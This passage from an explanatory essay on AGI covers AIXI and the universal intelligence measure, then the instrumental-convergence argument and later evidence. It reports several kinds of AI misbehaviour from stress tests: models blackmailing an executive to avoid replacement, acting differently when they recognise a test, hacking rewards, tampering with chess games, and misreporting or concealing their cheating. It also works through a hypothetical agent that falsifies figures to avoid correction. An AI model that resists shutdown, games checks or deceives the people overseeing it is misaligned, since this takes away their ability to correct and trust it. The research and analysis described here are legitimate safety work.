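| Press left | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| Alternate | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.0250 | 0.1 | 0.0031 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Total | | | | 0.1375 | | 0.0166 |

The learner scores about eight times as high, and perfect chess adds only a thousandth of a point to its rival's total. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A program that also remembers its previous actions ranks higher, because it can discover that alternating between actions brings more reward. One that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still, because it will climb a playground slide in order to slide down. They did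 not know where humans would rank, since human brains are quite specialised for handling information from human senses, and thought some learning programs might rank higher.

The weights sum to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1, and no agent can score more than ten times as high as one that scores 0.1.

The definition measures only what an agent achieves. Legg and Hutter accepted that an agent that looked up its answers in an impossibly large table would score as well as one that reasoned. They also gave no credit for efficiency, since a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the measure with a competing definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, which implies that a machine with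 unlimited resources has no need of it.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

In 2000 Hutter had described the best possible agent, called AIXI, and he and Legg later derived the measure from it. AIXI is an exactly defined mathematical object that nobody can build. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each the starting weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence. Hypotheses that predicted well gain weight relative to the others, and those that gave the observation no chance drop to zero.

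Suppose that in the coin game there are only two hypotheses, that both coins are fair or that both are bent so that they land heads 90% of the time. The bent-coin program is two bits longer, so the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of fair coins, and the best guess is one head. Then two heads come up. Fair coins do this 25% of the time and bent ones 81% of the time, so the odds become 4 × 0.25 to 0.81, or about 1.2 to 1. Fair coins are still more likely, but AIXI bases its guess on the weighted average of its hypotheses, which now puts the chance of two more heads at 50% and the chance of one head at 36%. It therefore changes its guess to two.

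To plan, AIXI considers every sequence of actions it could take and every response it might get. It averages the total reward over the hypotheses, assuming that it will also choose the best action at each later step, and takes the action with the highest average.

AIXI's exploration follows from its planning. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The left one always gives half a point. The right one has a 30% chance of being a lever that gives one point every time, and otherwise it never gives anything. For a single pull, the left lever is better. With ten pulls to go, an agent that sticks to the left lever gets 5 points, while one that tries the right lever first can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 6.15, because it can use the left lever for the other nine pulls if the trial fails. With only two pulls left, the trial is no longer worthwhile. AIXI makes this calculation in every situation,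 so it experiments only when the knowledge is likely to increase its total reward. Many practical programs instead receive a bonus for anything new, and can keep seeking novelty when it brings no benefit.

AIXI is optimal on average but can still lose in a particular world. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a man repeatedly offers a player $10 notes, and the player learns to say yes each time. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but saying yes was still the intelligent choice.

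### Why nobody can run it, and what comes close

No program can calculate K for every environment. To prove that a program is the shortest, one must rule out all the shorter ones, but some of those will still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. Even if K could be calculated, the planning would be infeasible. With two actions and two possible responses at each step, a 20-step plan involves about a trillion sequences, and AIXI has to examine them under infinitely many hypotheses.

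The measure has the same problem, so Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it. A tester would generate short programs at random, use each as an environment, and weight the agent's results by program length. Replacing K with a measure that also counts running time would make the complexity computable. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in a test of letter sequences. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, had a complexity of 9. The results for human subjects looked reasonable. But sequences test only prediction, and in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness took up the harder task of testing agents that act.

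AIXI has approximations that are guaranteed to improve with more computing, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each small gain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, suggests that companies are already building a rough approximation in another way. Most of AIXI's work is prediction, and pretraining makes a model better at predicting a huge and varied body of data. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since it needs to store only what it fails to predict. A large enough model trained on wide enough data should therefore move towards the universal predictor inside AIXI. Adding search and planning would supply the rest of the agent.

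This supports the view that present methods could take AI much further, but does not prove it. The theory describes an ideal limit and gives no estimate of how close a model of a given size will come to it. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of current models, and leave open whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to plan in a way that resembles AIXI's.

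### Objections to the measure

K depends on the language the programs are written in, or formally on the choice of a "reference machine" that runs them. If the machine in the toy example had a built-in instruction for chess, the chess program would shrink from 10 bits to 3, and the other two programs would grow by 2 bits each to make room. The chess player would then score 0.129 and the learner 0.034, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

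The standard defence is that any reference machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so complexities differ by at most a constant. But a constant of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter admitted the problem. They expected it to matter little for very capable agents as long as the reference machine was simple, but they had no satisfactory rule for choosing one.

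Hutter and Jan Leike later examined how bad the choice could be, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs three deliberately bad choices. One reference machine scrambles the agent's early actions so thoroughly that, if only the early rewards count, every way of behaving is equally good. Another gives so much weight to worlds where departing from a fixed routine brings permanent ruin that AIXI follows the routine for as long as it brings a tolerable reward. AIXI then never learns that departing from the routine is safe, because it would have to depart from it to find out. Whether it explores sensibly therefore depends on the weights it starts with. A third machine stops a cut-down, computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

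*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration helps, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a time as if it were true. This repairs the agent's learning, but the measure still depends on the reference machine as much as before. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible, so that real-world data in effect determines the weights.

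Some critics reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason to favour the simple ones. Another objection is that the measure averages over all computable environments. Nearly all of these have nothing to do with medicine, trade or physics, so an agent could be valuable in our world while doing badly in most of them. Genewein and colleagues answer that one could limit the set to tasks of present and future human interest, but somebody would then have to decide which tasks belong in it, and a hard limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Without applying the measure literally, they use it to argue that intelligence is a continuum, with human-level AGI at one point, superintelligence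 well beyond it and AIXI at the end.

A more technical complaint invokes the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, conclude from it that no finite system can feasibly perform well in all computable environments. Legg and Hutter had answered an earlier version of this objection in 2007. Their measure does not weight all environments equally, so the theorem does not apply, and an agent that exploits simple patterns does score higher. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no finite machine could reach the top of the scale, but the scale can still rank agents that fall short of it.

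The hardest problem for the theory is that AIXI cannot model itself as part of the world. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable, so none of those worlds contains it. It therefore cannot represent itself as something its surroundings could alter, or correctly model a second AIXI it is negotiating with. This is a large gap in a theory of the most intelligent possible agent, because real systems run on hardware and interact with other such systems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the framework to agents that reason about worlds containing universal agents, including themselves. Genewein and colleagues regard this as an answer to both difficulties, though it is no closer to a working program than AIXI is.

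### Is any intelligence general?

Legg and Hutter called their quantity universal intelligence and did not assume that people have much of it. The distinction between universal and human intelligence came up again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the phrase means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, people seem general to themselves only because they do not notice the problems they cannot handle. His example was chess, which people play poorly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough lines of play in memory.

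Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks this is approximately true of both the brain and today's AI models. He found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

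LeCun and his co-authors addressed this reply two months later in the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a general computer. Even if it is, they write, its limits of memory, time and attention confine it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people.

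Hassabis's criterion is too easy to meet. An old home computer with unlimited time and memory could also run any learning program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. The chess example shows that people reach a low level at chess, but LeCun needs to show that there are many things they cannot learn at all. Someone can be mediocre at an enormous variety of things, so a low level of skill does not rule out generality. In 2010, Goertzel had proposed a formal definition of how general an intelligence is, as distinct from how great it is.

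The disagreement is partly about wording. Both sides accept that people can learn a wide range of things, and that a finite system has to specialise to some degree. But Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle, whereas Hassabis considers brains extremely general. The two sides also disagree about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up AGI as its goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could also do things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work, because testing it would take an ever-growing list of tasks. Their own definition has a similar problem, because somebody would have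 to decide which tasks are important.

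## Why a far more capable system might act against human interests (the argument of 2008 to 2014 and the evidence since)

Legg and Hutter's equation scores an agent by how much reward it earns, and takes the rewards as given. It doesn't address what a very capable machine would aim at, or how it would treat people who got in its way. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro took up that question at the AGI conference in March 2008, arguing that even a chess-playing robot could do harm. The transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes a robot that, in order to play more chess, resists anyone who tries to switch it off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources.

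Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made related arguments in the same years. Together, these arguments form the main case that a superintelligent system could harm people without hating them or malfunctioning. In these arguments, a "goal" is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about, as a chess program chooses moves that lead to checkmate. A system can have a goal in this sense without feelings or consciousness.

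### The argument in four steps

None of the three set the argument out in exactly this form, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Capability does not fix goals. A system can be extremely capable and aim at almost anything.
2. Most goals are easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gains resources and prevents interference. Capable systems will therefore tend to pursue these instrumental goals.
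3. Training does not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intend.
4. A system with a large enough advantage over people can stop them from correcting it.
5. A system far more capable than people could therefore pursue goals that nobody intended, at people's expense, and nobody could stop it.

The first premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. For example, a superintelligence might only want to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He also repeats Yudkowsky's warning about old science fiction magazine covers that showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had assumed that a creature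 with a wholly different history would share their tastes.

Omohundro supplied the second premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which describes "drives" as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word, because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people file a tax return because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, and nobody would call that a drive. His list of instrumental goals covers survival, better reasoning, better technology, more resources and "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's present goals. An agent that aims at X has reason to keep that aim, because it can expect less X if somebody changes its aim to Y.

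Omohundro illustrated the third premise by supposing that the chess robot keeps a count of the games it has won, and that its designers tell it to make that count as large as possible. A clever enough robot will stop playing and just increase the count. Yudkowsky made this premise the centre of his work. The fourth premise appears most fully in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which considers what happens if one system gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

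### A restaurant with a booking agent

A restaurant owner gives an AI agent the job of keeping the tables full. The skills this takes, such as predicting who will cancel and writing persuasive messages, would work just as well for sending customers to the restaurant next door. The first premise of the argument is that improving the agent's planning would make it better at either job without determining which one it does.

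The second premise can be put as a calculation. Suppose that the owner will replace the agent tomorrow with probability p, that the agent fills a tables a night and its replacement would fill b, and that the agent's goal covers the T nights after that. By preventing the replacement, the agent can expect to gain

p × T × (a − b) tables.

With a 10% chance of replacement, 30 nights, and 16 tables a night against 15, the gain is 0.1 × 30 × 1 = 3 tables. An agent that aims only to fill tables will interfere if it expects to lose fewer than 3 tables by doing so, counting the risk that the owner notices. If its goal covers only tonight, T is zero and it has no reason to interfere. If the replacement would do better, the gain is negative and the agent should help with the handover. Self-preservation is therefore useful for many goals but not all.

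Adding the third premise increases the agent's gain from staying in place. The owner wants real diners, but in training the agent earned reward for every table the booking system listed as taken. It may have learned to fill the list, using invented guests when there are too few real ones. Measured by the list, it fills all 20 tables and an honest replacement fills 15, so the gain rises to 15 tables. An owner who finds out about the invented guests will certainly replace the agent, so p is 1 and the gain is 150. The agent gains more from avoiding correction when its goal is further from the owner's.

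Today, the owner of such an agent can see that the restaurant is empty and cut off the agent's access. An agent as capable as a good restaurant manager could make excuses until the low takings exposed the problem. One far more capable than the owner and all his advisers might falsify the figures so consistently that no check would expose it, or make the restaurant unable to open without it.

Only the fourth premise needs a large advantage. The first and third apply to simple programs, and the second applies once a system can foresee that someone may stop it, which present models can do. But the size of the advantage also affects the second premise, because a more capable agent risks less by interfering. An agent with the same goal throughout might behave well for years while it expected to lose more than it gained by interfering, and then stop behaving well once it expected to gain more.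 Bostrom wrote in 2012 that the behaviour of such an agent "would instantly take a sinister turn", and in his 2014 book he called this the treacherous turn. It implies that good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

### Whether intelligence brings better goals

Some critics reject the first premise because they expect a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is right and act on it. Mark Waser, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics because cooperation is advantageous. Philosophers who believe in objective moral facts can argue that anyone who fully understood those facts would want to act on them.

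Bostrom's reply is compatible with the existence of moral facts. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and his ability to plan is what would matter to other people. A machine could likewise be excellent at achieving its goals and lack whatever faculty makes moral facts persuasive. Cooperation, meanwhile, benefits an agent only while the agent needs the other party.

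The thesis is weaker than it sounds because it is only about what is possible. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, notes that Bostrom answers some critics by supposing that designers "could" give an AI final goals that are stable and override everything else. People's goals are often neither stable nor overriding. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child before they care much about children, expecting to come to love it. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a narrower thesis, that very intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he cites the theoretical example of AIXI, which pursues whatever reward its designer chooses.

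None of this shows that a machine people build is likely to have a strange goal. Developers train models on a huge amount of human writing and then reward them for being helpful and honest, rather than picking goals at random from Bostrom's graph. If the first premise is true, we can't rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals, but whether training produces them is a separate question.

### LeCun and the drive to survive

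Yann LeCun has long objected that the second premise wrongly attributes human nature to machines. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals try to survive, and social animals try to dominate each other, because evolution favoured ancestors that did. In their view, a computer program has no such history and will have no such drives unless somebody builds them in.

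But the argument never relied on an inborn drive. Bostrom assumes that a machine may place no value on its own survival, and says it would still have reason to keep running if its goal lay in the future. In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that a robot sent for coffee can't fetch it if it is dead. LeCun gave a better answer, that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In the restaurant example, the owner would reward the agent for accepting replacement as well as for full tables. If that worked, the agent would have no reason to resist, so the dispute becomes about whether training can achieve this.

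Other doubts concern how general the instrumental goals are. Omohundro thought that almost every advanced system would come to act like the perfectly rational agent of economics, which assigns each outcome a number and maximises the expected value. He argued that agents with inconsistent preferences lose resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for three journeys and end up where they started. He expected a system that could rewrite itself to remove such inconsistencies and then protect the numbers it assigns to outcomes from change.

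Bostrom was not convinced. An inconsistent agent loses little if nobody exploits the inconsistency, and fixing it takes resources. He gives similar exceptions for other items on his list. An agent may change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, and one that can get reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence. He notes that the larva of the sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to settle on. But he also argues that even a modest goal can lead to endless activity. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check that there really were 32. This happens only if the machine maximises the probability of success and nothing counts against further checking. Today's models are not obviously built that way, and they usually stop when they have finished a task.

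The best-known evidence that models might act to preserve themselves came from stress tests in 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published that June, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%.

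The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and the rates are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic describes such tests as simulations of difficult or high-stakes situations, meant to catch behaviour that ordinary testing is likely to miss. Anthropic and OpenAI stress-tested each other's models later that year, and both warned that the results did not necessarily reflect real-world behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

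It is also unclear why the models resorted to blackmail. They were trained on a great deal of fiction, and may have been completing the obvious story suggested by an affair and a threatened shutdown in the same inbox. But when Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. One might expect the opposite if the model had only been completing a story. The result also suggests that a model can behave better when it recognises a test, which makes every other test harder to interpret.

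### Why training might install the wrong goal

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They rely heavily on the third premise. They write that AI systems are grown rather than crafted, because developers do not set a model's weights by hand and cannot read its goals from them. They compare training with evolution, which favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. Humans therefore developed a taste for sweetness, and later used their intelligence to invent sweeteners without calories. A far more capable AI might likewise satisfy what it had learned to seek in ways its developers did not intend.

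Simple programs have shown the problem for years. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review for MIRI, describes a program that learned to drive a simulated boat in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. In another case, a program trained to find pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise which hospitals had more pneumonia patients. Both programs did well on the measure used in training. Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

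Tests since 2025 have weakened the objection that those programs were too simple to know what anyone wanted, whereas a modern language model can explain the point of a boat race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that models exploited bugs in the scoring of their tasks even though they showed, when asked, that they knew users would not want this. In one test, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions, and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Asking it not to "reward hack" reduced the rate to 70%. A model can therefore represent the intended goal accurately and still act on a different one, as the first premise allows.

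In early 2025 the research group Palisade ran an experiment similar to Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot. It told seven models to win against Stockfish, a chess program that none of them could beat fairly. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 tried to tamper with the game unprompted, while older models did so only after the researchers suggested it. Both o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade said that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them "to be relentless". The models were trying to win a game and had no need of survival or resources for their own sake, so the experiment is stronger evidence that models will use unintended methods than that they will seek power.

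Rogero describes an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Later training with human ratings removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that it was still following instructions when it cheated. The other misconduct then spread much less. Rogero adds that this method has known gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

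### How often current models cheat

A public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 suggests that developers can reduce cheating considerably. Its reward-hacking test gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeats every variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others from Faisal.

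| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise because there were so few scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is unreliable, but chance cannot explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so higher capability does not necessarily raise the rate, whatever the developers changed.

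Other tests give quite different numbers. CheatBench, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in autumn 2026, put the chance of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Grok does badly on both tests, but the differences mean that no single figure shows how honest a model is in general.

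Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and found a narrower spread of cheating rates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimums, because the AI monitor used to detect cheating may have missed some. The institute saw no clear link between capability and cheating and thought the details of training mattered more. When questioned afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

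Rogero's review found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cheating rises with capability on some benchmarks and falls on others, and on several, one developer's models are exceptions to the trend. It is more widely agreed that the cheating has become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, apparently to cheat on it.

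### Cheating that spreads among agents

Almost all these tests examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and run its code against a set of tests. One test contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass and told the agent to report any task it could not complete as specified. An honest agent could therefore only fail the test or report the problem, so any agent that passed had cheated.

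When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Teams of 4 and 16 shared a file of their members' earlier work, and 33% of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who later saw a colleague's cheat labelled "accepted" in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

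Vaid then showed agents the same cheat and varied the file's description of it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer judged the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file, 59 still cheated, though nearly all had seen it labelled as rejected. The timing of warnings also mattered. After a colleague warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

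Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent by planting one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

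The cheating did not always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty file). When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% in the comparison group. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

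These agents were not scheming to survive or gain power. Vaid offers two explanations: the label worked as permission, and the cheat supplied a method that honest code lacked. The finding bears on the third premise because the same weights and the same rule produced very different conduct depending on what other agents had done. A developer who tested the model on its own would have seen a low rate of cheating and might have expected the same from a thousand copies working together. The finding also complicates the hope that AI systems will police each other, because the reviewer was good at catching cheats but other agents copied some of the ones it caught.

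### When people can no longer correct the system

Critics of the fourth premise say that intelligence is not the same as power. A computer program needs electricity, chips and people to maintain them, and clever people often fail to get their way. Omohundro answered that a system treats any barrier to its goal as another problem to solve. A good planner does this, but some of these problems may have no solution. People do make the barriers easier to overcome by giving agents access to their email, money and computer code.

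Bostrom's clearest cases assume a single superintelligence with no serious rival. He admitted in 2012 that other powerful systems would complicate its reasons for acting, and that these complications were not fully understood. Rivals might keep one another in check, or find it easier to bargain with each other than with people. People also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and about whether humans might lose influence even without a hostile system.

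Experiments can provide some evidence on the first three premises, since these already apply to existing models. Some models knowingly break rules, some act to avoid replacement in contrived settings, and training changes how often they do either. But people could still switch off every system tested so far, so no result shows how a system would act if they could not. A low rate of cheating may mean that the model has the intended goal, that cheating was not worth the risk, or that the testers missed it. AISI warned that more capable models might try harder to conceal what they did. A high rate of cheating does not show that a model would try to seize power, since most cheating is a shortcut through a tedious or impossible task.

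Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers stop trying to keep such systems submissive, because he expected that to fail once the systems were much smarter than people. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he wanted developers to build in something like a maternal instinct. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal, which was to build systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to humans.

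The first two premises support Hinton's proposal. If a very capable system can have any goal, it can have the goal of caring for people, and a system that cared about them would have reason to resist any change that would make it stop caring. The difficulty is again the third premise, because Hinton admitted he did not know how to build such an instinct. Maternal care took a very long time to evolve, and mothers mostly direct it at their own young. A mother also overrules her child when she thinks she knows better, so even if the proposal worked, people would have to live with the system's judgement of what was good for them.

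## Tests of whether AI has become general (2018 to 2026)

Hinton was worried about systems much smarter than people, and nobody can judge how close those are without a way to tell when a system has matched human general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is exact, but no program can calculate it. Since 2018, companies and researchers have proposed testable definitions of AGI. Some compare machines with people at paid work, others at learning new skills or on psychologists' tests of mental ability. The people used for comparison also vary, from a typical adult to Einstein, so a system can pass one test and fall far short on another.

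### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan point out that such definitions leave open whether the machine has to beat the best person at each job, an average one or a random one. It is also unclear whether "most" is measured by jobs or by pay. In an economy of eight cleaners who each earn $20,000 a year and two lawyers who each earn $200,000, a machine that could do everything the lawyers do would cover 20% of the jobs but 71% of the pay.

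Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, favors an "economic Turing test", in which an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI.

OpenAI has a more modest test called GDPval, which gives models tasks from a range of occupations. But it reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). That left open whether the model met the company's own definition. A high score would have been only partial evidence anyway, because someone can do separate tasks well and still be unable to hold down the job. The definition's standard also shifts over time, because work that machines do cheaply loses much of its market price,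 so the most valuable work tends to be whatever they cannot yet do.

### AGI as a term in a contract

The term AGI took on legal meaning in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology, but its rights did not extend to AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute that claim. Leaked documents, which Fletcher and Khan discuss, showed that the companies had agreed that OpenAI could declare AGI only after its systems had generated $100 billion in profits.

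Profit is a poor test of generality because a narrow system might reach the threshold by being very good at selling advertisements, while a general system would not reach it if OpenAI gave it away. Fletcher and Khan add that such a clause can reward both companies for delaying and for being vague about what their models can do. Elon Musk used the ambiguity in a lawsuit against OpenAI, claiming in a 2024 filing that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI.

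OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. The new terms required independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI, and they let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI was verified. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, and a declaration of AGI now has little financial effect.

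### Learning new skills: the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two students speak French equally well, but one learned it in a year and the other in ten, the first is the better learner.

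His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles that the solver should not have been able to practise. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every blue shape falls until it hits a red line. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first series, ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly competition. In the harder ARC-AGI-2, at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle.

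Models have caught up on both series. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second in 2026. In the competition, where programs have to run offline, the best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level:

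score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions sharply lowers the score of an AI that tries everything until something works.

People solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. Nine months later the table looked like this:

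| Model | ARC's standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
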